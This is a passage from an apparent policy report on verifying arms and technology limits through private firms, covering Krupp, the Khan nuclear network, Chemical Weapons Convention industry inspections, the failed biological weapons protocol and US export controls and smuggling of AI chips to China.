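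The Nuremberg prosecutors quoted these documents as evidence of a long conspiracy to prepare for aggressive war. After hearing the prosecution's case, the judges dismissed the aggressive-war charges in April 1948, though they convicted most of the defendants of other crimes. The documents are good evidence for the Bofors contract and the purpose of IvS, which several sources support, but poor evidence that Krupp had foreseen Hitler's rearmament or that the inspectors accomplished little.

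Burns and Urquidi judged the inspectors fairly favourably. They thought the commissions had missed details but no important evasion inside Germany, though they added that people who violate treaties may leave no documents for historians to find. Design work was probably the hardest to detect, because a drawing office needs no foundry or test range and can move. From 1925 to 1927, Krupp and the army ran an artillery design office in Berlin under the false name Koch und Kienzle.

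Some companies wouldn't take part. According to Burns and Urquidi, the chemical giant I.G. Farben refused to help the army develop gas weapons, apparently because it feared for its business abroad. A firm with foreign customers has more to lose from a scandal than an arms maker whose main customer is its own government.

### The Khan network

Unlike Krupp's engineers, who took their knowledge out of the country under a limit, the network around Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, brought knowledge and equipment into countries that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. In 1975 Khan took designs for Urenco's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, back to Pakistan,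 and he soon ran the country's enrichment programme.

Khan bought much of the equipment from European firms and middlemen. From the late 1980s, some of the same people helped him sell to other governments, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya placed the most ambitious order, for a complete enrichment plant and a bomb design. All three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which set their limit on nuclear weapons at zero.

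The business was spread across several countries. Designs, training and some equipment came from Pakistan. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, handled orders and payments through trading firms in Dubai. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts under a contract worth about $3.4 million, workshops in Turkey supplied electrical equipment, and engineers in South Africa built a piping system for the Libyan plant. Swiss, German and British businessmen who had supplied Pakistan's programme found manufacturers and gave technical advice.

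American and British intelligence services followed the network for several years before they acted. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed containers of centrifuge parts being shipped from Malaysia through Dubai to Libya. Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced that it would give up its programme. It then handed over equipment and documents that identified the suppliers. One container had stayed on the ship, and the Libyans reported it when it arrived the following March.

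Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan later retracted the confession. How much Pakistan's government and army knew is still disputed. Courts in several countries tried his associates, but few went to prison for long. As in 1933, the states with the best information were reluctant to let it be used as evidence. The Swiss government, citing security, shredded many of the files in its own case in 2007.

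### Why export licences missed it

A national licensing office checks goods leaving its own territory against a list and reviews the declared buyer and use. Khan's associates exploited each part of this check.

They bought unfinished parts, general-purpose machines and materials that fell outside the lists or just below the thresholds, and declared harmless uses for them. The managers of the Malaysian factory told police they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. The declared buyer was often a trading company in Dubai, a port that handles enormous quantities of ordinary goods, so the licensing office had no reason to ask about Libya. Smugglers of AI chips have since used similar indirect routes.

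Some countries had hardly any export controls. Malaysia passed a comprehensive law on strategic exports only in 2010, and the United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, passed one in 2007. In a February 2004 report, the Malaysian police found little reason to charge the factory with a crime.

Even an attentive official would have seen only part of the scheme, and a shipment of motors from Turkey or of metal parts from Malaysia looked much less alarming than the two together. Comparing import and export records would not have exposed the fraud either, though the League's drafters had hoped this method would work for guns. The parts really did go to Dubai, and the false statement was about where they would go next.

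Brokers were even harder to catch. A dealer in one country can introduce a factory in a second to a buyer in a third and collect a fee without ever handling the goods. Nothing is exported from the dealer's own country, so the dealer needs a licence there only if the law covers the deal itself.

### Rules for foreign orders

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set early limits on what foreign shipyards could supply. Its five members could not let their yards build a warship for an outside state that exceeded the treaty's size and armament limits for members' own ships of that type. When a yard took an order from an outside state, its government had to promptly tell the other members the dates when the contract was signed and the keel was laid. Members also promised not to sell or give their existing warships to foreign navies. These rules kept private yards from supplying outsiders with battleships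 that no member could have, and gave members years of warning about new ships.

The 1922 treaty's rules would have done little about the design office IvS. The treaty did not limit submarines, and the Netherlands, Spain, Finland and Sweden had not joined it. Even if Spain had been a member, it would not have had to report the submarine built at Cádiz, because the duty to report applied to ships built for a foreign power and this one had no buyer. The treaty also did not cover drawings, so a design office could sell plans to any yard as long as it did not build the ship itself.

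Brokering laws are meant to cover the person who arranges the deal. In 1996 the United States began requiring American arms brokers to register and obtain licences even when they worked abroad and the weapons never entered the country. The European Union agreed in 2003 that its members should license brokering on their territory, and encouraged them to do the same for their citizens' brokering elsewhere. Article 10 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires each party to regulate conventional arms brokering that takes place under its jurisdiction. These measures may include requiring brokers to register or obtain written authorisation.

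Nobody knows how many states control brokers in practice. A UN group of experts reported in 2007 that only about 40 had specific laws on brokering. There must be more now, since the Arms Trade Treaty has over 110 parties, but that number is a generous estimate because parties describe their own laws, and some have never filed the initial report in which they are supposed to do so. The United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, are not parties.

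Critics usually object that Article 10 lets each state decide almost everything. It does not define brokering or say whether a state must control its citizens abroad, so a dealer can move to a country with a weaker law. It also applies only to complete weapons in the treaty's main categories, although other articles cover the export of ammunition and parts. A broker who arranged the sale of gun barrels or submarine drawings, the kind of goods the German firms mostly dealt in, could therefore fall outside it.

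### Closing the gaps after Khan

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession, addresses countries without adequate laws. It requires every UN member to prohibit private parties from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. The controls must cover export, transit and re-export, the financing and transport of shipments, and brokering. The Council used its power to bind all states, so a government could not stay out as it could with a treaty. Had the resolution been in force earlier, Malaysia and the Emirates would have needed laws that could stop the Libyan shipments.

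Some governments objected that fifteen states should not legislate for nearly two hundred. A more practical criticism is that the resolution asks for "appropriate effective" controls without saying what would count. A committee collects national reports and matches states that need help with states that offer it, but it does not inspect anyone or punish a country that has a good law but no customs officers trained to apply it. The resolution also defines its targets as people who act without a state's lawful authority, so Khan might not have fitted the definition if Pakistani officials had approved his sales. It does not cover conventional arms or AI chips.

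The Additional Protocol addresses the problem that each licensing office sees only its own part of the trade. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, adopted the model text in 1997, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. A state that accepts it must report its exports of listed nuclear equipment every quarter, including the quantity, destination and place of intended use. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the delivery. States must also declare domestic workshops, private or not, that make certain enrichment equipment. Inspectors can compare all this with what they find on site, and ask about any machine that the exporting state reported but the importing state did not declare.

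Around 140 states have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary. Pakistan has only an older type of agreement that covers selected sites, North Korea has no protocol, and Iran stopped applying its own in 2021. Governments can also report only what their companies tell them. The Malaysian factory's managers said they were making parts for the oil industry, so Malaysia would presumably have reported nothing about the centrifuges. The equipment list also leaves out many dual-use goods, which Khan's buyers preferred.

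Export reports never include refused orders, although these can be the best warning. A company that turns down a suspicious customer knows what the customer wanted, and the customer will probably try another company next. After the Khan affair, the IAEA set up a small unit to analyse the nuclear trade and asked firms, through their governments, to pass on suspicious enquiries. Firms take part voluntarily, and those most willing to help are probably not the ones a smuggler would choose.

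## Inspecting private chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since April 1997, governments may not possess chemical weapons, and many private plants must report what they make and admit international inspectors. No other treaty has combined a ban on state weapons with so much routine inspection of private industry.

In late 1932 a committee of the Disarmament Conference, with members from ten countries, studied how to stop governments from preparing for chemical war. It concluded in the League of Nations' *Reply to the Questionnaire Submitted by the Bureau to the Special Committee* (1932) that a ban on making or owning dual-use chemicals was unworkable. Forbidding only armies to stock them would achieve little, because an army could requisition them from factories. Governments could ban mustard gas, which had no known peaceful use, but manufacturers could quickly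 make it from thiodiglycol and other commonly traded chemicals.

The committee knew of one kind of factory inspection that worked. Some countries taxed products such as salt and alcohol, and stationed officials in the factories or let them enter at any time. But manufacturers can turn one chemical into so many others that inspectors looking for war preparations would have had to watch nearly the whole industry. Such inspections would have exposed trade secrets, and a government could still have hidden capacity by storing half-finished products or spare machine parts.

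The committee also expected factories to convert to weapons production as soon as war broke out, so it thought inspection would only delay chemical warfare and counted this as a failure. Under a cap, however, such a delay can be enough.

### Why the industry changed its mind

When governments signed the CWC in January 1993, factories could still convert quickly to making weapons, but the politics had changed. In the 1980s Iraq attacked Iranians and its own Kurdish population with chemical weapons, and Western companies had supplied many of the ingredients and much of the equipment. In 1989 Alcolac, an American firm, pleaded guilty to illegally exporting thiodiglycol that went to Iran. Companies faced more such scandals and stricter export controls, and inspections let them show that their plants had nothing to do with weapons. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors but accepted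 intrusive inspection in 1987.

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association and its counterparts in Europe and Japan chose to help write the treaty, and advised negotiators in Geneva on how plants worked and what firms needed to keep secret. In September 1989, industry representatives met officials in Canberra and publicly supported a ban.

Governments also began trial inspections of their own countries' plants in the late 1980s. These generally suggested that inspectors could check a declared activity without taking away details of the process, especially if they had agreed with the plant beforehand on what they needed to see. The trials were an easy test, because the firms had volunteered and the inspectors usually came from the same country. But they gave companies practical experience to discuss, rather than just the idea of foreign inspectors in their factories.

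The negotiators also gave inspectors an easier task than the 1932 committee had imagined. Inspectors would visit some of the declared plants rather than follow every chemical to its final use. They would look for signs of weapons work with instruments that could identify traces of a chemical.

### A ban by purpose, with lists for the inspectors

Under the CWC, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but not in a bomb. The Trench, a website about disarmament, traces this rule to the League's draft disarmament treaty of 1932 to 1934. The rule also covers chemicals not yet invented, which partly answers the 1932 committee's objection that any list would soon be out of date.

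Inspectors still need lists of chemicals because they cannot visit every owner of a toxic chemical to check its purpose. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, uses three lists, called schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains that Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but little large-scale production, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. The treaty also covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because these plants may have equipment suitable for making weapons.

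| Class | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams a year in a medical or research laboratory | The same |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 tonne a year for most chemicals | 10 tonnes a year for most chemicals |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

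A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for uses such as testing gas masks. The Schedule 2 thresholds also apply to firms that process or consume the chemicals, so a factory cannot avoid the thresholds by buying thiodiglycol instead of making it.

### A plant that makes ink solvent

Suppose a company makes 800 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year for ink manufacturers. This amount is below the threshold, so the company does not have to declare the plant. In the autumn it takes on a new customer and expects to make six tonnes the following year.

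The company now has to tell its national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. In Britain this office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the office's work on declarations, inspections and licences. The government must send the OPCW a forecast at least 60 days before the new year begins, identifying the plant and its owner and giving the expected quantity and purpose. Within 90 days after the year ends, the government reports what the plant actually made.

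The plant still gets no routine inspection at six tonnes. If the company forecasts 14 tonnes for the third year, the site becomes open to inspection. If the order arrives mid-year instead, the government must report the extra production at least five days before it starts. After a first visit, the OPCW and the government normally sign an agreement on how later inspections of the site will work.

If output then falls back to 800 kilograms, the duties continue because the Schedule 2 rules also cover output in the previous three years. A company therefore cannot make 14 tonnes one year and leave the system the next. But the threshold applies to each plant, so a company could make 900 kilograms at each of 20 plants, or 18 tonnes in a year, without declaring any of it. This would be legal if the thiodiglycol went into ink.

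### Inside the factory

OPCW staff choose Schedule 2 sites mainly by risk. A computer selects Schedule 3 and other organic plants by weighted random draw. Each country's yearly limit for these random inspections is three plus 5 percent of its declared sites in the two classes, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites therefore gets at most eight visits, and one with 1,000 sites gets at most 20, or 2 percent. This limits the burden but gives the lightest coverage to the largest chemical industries, which the 1932 committee thought could convert fastest.

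Plants get at least 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection, which can last up to four days. Schedule 3 and other organic plants get five days' notice, and the visit normally lasts one day. According to NACWC, India's national authority, its officers arrive before the inspectors to help the plant prepare, and a member of the plant's staff then briefs the inspectors. The UK government (2016) gives British firms a written guide with separate advice for each class of plant.

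Inspectors look at the tanks where raw materials arrive, the reactors and pipes, the storage areas and the waste treatment. At a Schedule 2 plant, they also compare records of purchases, production and sales to see whether any of the chemical is missing. At other organic plants, they see records only if the host government agrees. At every type of plant, they check whether it has been making Schedule 1 chemicals.

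Unlike the League's 1934 draft, which exempted manufacturing processes, the CWC lets inspectors see the equipment, but the plant limits what they learn from it:

- Staff can cover equipment, papers and screens that have nothing to do with the inspection. If this leaves a question open, the government must try to answer it in another way.
- The plant's own employees can take the samples. Software on the inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, which keeps the rest of the recipe hidden.
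- Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW, and governments can reject individual inspectors in advance.

The US Congress went further by barring samples from leaving the United States, letting companies that object insist on a search warrant, and allowing the president to refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The president's power to refuse is a poor precedent, because the treaty contains no such exception and other governments could claim the same right.

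### Two hundred visits a year

The OPCW (2025) counts 5,502 declarable industrial sites in its annual report for 2024, of which 5,072 were open to inspection in 80 countries. The count does not separate private plants from state-owned ones. Inspectors made 200 visits during the year, compared with 241 a year before the pandemic.

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
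| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

At this rate, inspectors would need about 32 years to visit each of the other organic plants once. If they chose at random each year, each plant would have about a 27 percent chance of being visited at least once in ten years. A company that wanted to make an illegal chemical for a few months might accept that risk.

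The 200 inspections found no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 cases the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Three plants turned out not to be subject to inspection because their declarations had been filled in wrongly. Inspectors took samples on only six visits. These results suggest that much of the work consists of correcting paperwork. They are reassuring about declared plants but provide little evidence about any plant that a government has kept out of its declarations.

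Governments are often late with their declarations too. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 countries that had declared relevant industrial activities for 2024. Of these, 21 missed the deadline, and Kuwait was a year late.

The trade records are worse. For 2023, governments reported 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals that were large enough to require declaration, and the exporter's and importer's figures disagreed in 567 of them, or 70 percent. Most of these mismatches are probably innocent, since customs offices classify goods differently and a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, but a real diversion would be hard to recognise among so many.

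### No trade with outsiders

Members of the CWC may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. They can sell Schedule 3 chemicals to these countries only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for permitted purposes and will not be re-exported. For 2023, seven members reported such sales to three outside countries.

The rule gave firms a commercial reason to support the treaty. When the US Senate considered ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. This lobbying estimate may have been high. Still, opponents found it harder to claim that they were protecting business when the industry itself was asking for a treaty that would bring inspectors into its plants.

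As of September 2025, only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, although Israel had signed it. The convention's limits on chemical trade with non-members can't fully explain why so many countries joined, because many of the 193 members have hardly any chemical industry. Egypt and Israel have stayed out despite these limits, for reasons that have more to do with each other than with chemical sales.

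### Plants that nobody declares

Routine inspectors visit only sites that governments have declared. To find hidden plants elsewhere, the treaty provides for challenge inspections, in which any member can demand a visit at short notice to any site in another member country. The host cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. But no government had requested one by October 2025, so the procedure had been tested only in exercises. A government that requests one might have to reveal secret intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

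Small batch plants are another weakness. They make different products in the same equipment, a few tonnes at a time, and can often switch quickly. This may make them more suitable for weapons work than a huge plant that can make only methanol. Yet many fall below the 200-tonne threshold for listing, which the methanol plant exceeds. Lower thresholds would bring in many more small companies, and the OPCW already visits only 3 percent of the larger ones.

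New production methods and drugs make tonnage an even poorer guide. Small reactors that run continuously can produce a lot in little space. Some companies use engineered microbes to make chemicals, and governments disagree about whether this counts as production "by synthesis", the wording of the rule for other organic plants. Some modern drugs are active in tiny doses, so a dangerous quantity could be far below any threshold. Member governments discussed microbial production and these drugs in 2024.

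Routine industry inspection can do little about a government that lies about its own weapons, as Syria shows. Syria joined the CWC in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Under questioning, it amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents. Inspectors had raised 26 issues by the end of 2024 and considered only seven resolved. In 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a state research centre, which Syria had not explained six years later.

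Syrian forces used chlorine as a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans using any toxic chemical this way, but its industry declarations did not cover chlorine because it is not on any of the treaty's three schedules. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of exporting isopropanol to Syria without the required licences. Isopropanol, also unlisted, is a common solvent that can be an ingredient of sarin.

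After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors back in. In July 2025 the head of the OPCW (2025) said he had no doubt that the old government had continuously tried to mislead the organisation, but without success. This is generous, because the inspectors knew that the declaration was incomplete but could not establish what was missing. According to the OPCW (2026), inspectors had visited 20 locations by March 2026, at least two of which might have had to be declared. The authorities had also handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

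### The biological protocol of 2001

The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectorate. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add one, and in March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a complete draft. Under it, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. An international body would have visited some declared facilities at random and investigated suspected violations.

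The United States rejected the draft that July. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not make cheating easier to detect and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. In December the Americans tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

American drug companies had opposed random visits. Their most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor could learn a lot from a small sample or a few instrument readings. Chemical companies can more easily show inspectors their tanks without revealing their recipes. The drug companies also worried that a visit would start rumours about germ weapons or contaminate a sterile production line.

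Supporters replied that the host would control access during random visits and that inspectors would not take samples. Drug companies already admitted government safety inspectors, and several countries had held trial visits without apparent harm to business. These were good answers to the charge that every visit would expose secrets. But safety inspectors work under national law, and a company can sue in its own country's courts if one of them leaks a secret. The trial visits also had friendly hosts, as the chemical trials did.

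The replies were weaker on whether inspections would catch anyone. A government can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a small culture within days, using the same equipment it uses to make vaccines. Counting tonnes, which gives chemical inspectors a rough check, is little help with bacteria. The 1932 committee had noted that hospitals and laboratories everywhere kept dangerous bacteria, and concluded that nobody could effectively supervise research on them. Defenders of the protocol thought declarations and visits would still make a large secret programme harder to run, even if these measures could never prove that a country had none.

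Commercial secrets were probably only part of the American objection. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including a small plant built to test how easily someone could make germ weapons with commercial equipment. The protocol could have required the government to declare such work. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argued in CBW Magazine (2025) that an effective biological treaty would still need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

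### Why chemical companies put up with inspectors

The chemical industry got strict limits on each visit, so a company can know in advance how long inspectors may stay, what they are looking for and which records they may ask to see. Its foreign competitors face the same rules, and its own government deals with the OPCW on its behalf. Most plants will wait decades for a visit, which makes inspection cheap for companies but also weakens it.

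Protecting secrets was necessary but not sufficient, because the biological protocol offered much of the same protection and still failed. Two differences seem to have mattered more. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so its government wanted other countries inspected and had less to hide at home. Chemical companies would also have lost export sales if their country stayed outside the chemical treaty, while drug companies had little to gain from the biological protocol. Data centre owners may be closer to the drug companies' position, since they hold their customers' secrets as well as their own.

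## Export licences for AI chips and how chips get past them

The United States tries to control AI chips before they reach Chinese data centres, where no inspectorate counts them. It requires the companies that make and sell the chips to obtain export licences and check their customers. Many of these companies are in Taiwan and Southeast Asia, so the system depends on private firms outside American territory.

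### From design to data centre

US rules apply at every stage of making and selling Nvidia's chips. Nvidia designs the chips in California, and a contract factory called a foundry makes them, usually one of TSMC's in Taiwan. A packaging company joins the silicon to fast memory. A server maker then builds the chips into machines, which a distributor may resell to the company that runs the data centre.

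| Stage | What US rules require |
|---|---|
| Designer | Describes the chip truthfully to the foundry, and can ask BIS for approved status |
| Foundry | Treats an advanced chip as a controlled AI chip unless an exemption applies, and reports on some designers |
| Packager | Can confirm how many transistors the finished product has, if BIS has approved the packager |
| Server maker | Needs a licence for restricted buyers and destinations, because chips inside a server are still controlled |
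| Distributor | Needs a licence to send the servers on to those buyers and destinations, and must look into warning signs about customers |
| Data centre | May need permission to give Chinese companies large amounts of remote access, since November 2026 |

The US government claims authority over goods made in or shipped from the United States, and over some foreign goods. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that a foreign product usually falls under US rules if at least 25 percent of its content is American. The "foreign direct product" rules also cover certain goods made with American technology or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. A chip shipped from Taiwan to China can therefore need a US licence.

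This works because foundries need American software and machines to make advanced chips, and TSMC would risk losing its suppliers if it ignored the rules. A Chinese foundry that the United States has already cut off has much less to lose.

### What foundries must check

Few foundries can make advanced chips, so regulators can conveniently use them to supervise the much larger number of chip designers. But a designer can lie to its foundry. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found silicon from TSMC inside an AI processor made by Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply. Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

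In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS admitted in its next rule on foundries that this warning was too easy to avoid (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A customer could order silicon with slightly fewer than 50 billion transistors and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also prevented the foundry from examining the design.

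Since January 2025 a foundry has had to presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a controlled AI chip. It could overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is on a list of companies that BIS has approved. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing.
- The designer is "authorised", which means that it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and lets the foundry report on its orders to BIS every quarter.
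- The foundry or one of 24 approved packagers confirms that the finished product has too few transistors to be a powerful AI chip.

For authorised designers, the foundry also fills in a questionnaire about the customer. Warning signs include a freight company as the final destination and a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

In November 2026 BIS closed the transistor route for designers based in China and many other countries, or with parent companies there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that foundries must now check a designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately. BIS also required a licence to send AI chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. This affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify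 as authorised, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has approved them individually.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The threshold depended partly on how fast chips exchanged data with each other, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower connections but was still good at training models. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with one based on performance density, or computing power relative to the size of the chip. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop chips from reaching China through them. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences too.

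Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20. Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth before the US government restricted it in April 2025. The government relented in July, but China then discouraged its companies from buying it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to confirm that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

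BIS made two larger changes in 2026. In January it opened a legal route to China for the H200, a chip with about the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory. In November, alongside its rule on remote access, it required licences for AI chips going to five more countries, most of them in Southeast Asia.

### A volume cap run by exporters

Before January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this policy with case-by-case review for exports from the United States. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet these limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

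The rule also limits the quantity:

*exports of a chip model to China and Macau ≤ 50% of US sales of the same model for use in the United States*

The count of US sales starts when the model goes on sale and ends when the exporter applies for a licence. The legal limit is on total processing performance, but for a single model this is the same as counting chips. If a company has sold 800,000 H200s to American customers, it can send up to 400,000 to China. If it sells another 100,000 at home, it can apply to send another 50,000.

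China can therefore get at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases of any one model, and a smaller share of their total computing power, since American customers can also buy better chips. But the limit grows with American demand, and each eligible model has its own allowance, so there is no fixed ceiling. The limit also doesn't account for smuggling. If a smuggler falsely claims that a chip is for use in the United States, the sale could raise China's legal allowance by half a chip.

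Private companies do most of the checking. The exporter has to:

- provide its US sales figures and show that exports will not delay orders from American customers
- confirm that the chips are not for a military, intelligence or weapons use
- obtain a description of how the buyer screens its own customers and physically protects the chips
- list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries
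- have an American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale test the chips before they leave

The laboratory can test a sample from each shipment as long as it chooses the sample itself. This is a good check against an exporter that labels a powerful chip as a weaker one. But the test takes place in the United States, and the larger risk is that the chips reach a military user after delivery. To detect that, BIS depends on the exporter, which depends on what its Chinese customer tells it.

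Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and had to enter the United States for testing, so the US government also collected a 25 percent tariff on them.

### Chips approved and chips delivered

The US government approved the sale of 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* attributes the figure to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which also said that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. Nvidia and AMD could send all the approved chips under the 50 percent limit only if they had sold about 1.76 million of these models in the United States. Nvidia does not publish its sales by model and country, so outsiders cannot check whether the limit restricted exports.

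Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD received 272,000 of the approvals, or 31 percent. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The January rule excludes military users, but the Pentagon uses its own definition for its list, so a listed company can still get a licence. The rule also treats a chip as civilian if its owner and declared use are civilian, without taking into account how quickly the Chinese government could requisition it.

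Far fewer chips arrived. In late February 2026 an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July another official said that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October. This figure may include chips other than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At about $25,000 each, that would be roughly 100,000 chips. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

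Another 600,000 or so H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not let them into the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the US would count these chips as exported even though no mainland data centre could use them. At the same price they would be worth about $15 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sold, or one of the figures may be wrong. Either way, in the autumn of 2026 the Chinese government seems to have limited legal H200 imports more than the American cap did.

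### Smuggling cases

Smugglers mostly bring in chips that the United States will not license for China, or did not license at the time. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that it accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. That figure includes attempted exports, so it overstates what reached China. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes the case as an escalation in enforcement. Prosecutors alleged that members of the network bought chips under false pretences and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty.

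In the largest case, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March 2026 and accused him and others of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. The charges, summarised in BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, include faking documents and showing auditors dummy equipment. The servers were worth about $2.5 billion, but the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China. Later that month the authorities arrested three people who had allegedly certified that an order of 750 servers, worth about $170 million, was not going to China.

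Public records show much smaller amounts. The American nonprofit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts with small suppliers. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

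The same article counts another $4.6 billion worth of chips as having gone to China. C4ADS gives that figure as the total imports of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and does not claim that all of those chips were diverted.

The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records is larger than the sums in most of the individual cases. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The League of Nations had hoped to expose hidden arms sales by comparing trade records like this. Such records often disagree for innocent reasons, as the chemical inspectors' figures show, but a gap of more than $3 billion in one direction is hard to explain by late paperwork. These chips are legal to sell inside China, so Chinese importers presumably have less reason to hide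 them from customs than Malaysian exporters do.

### How many chips were smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power for AI.

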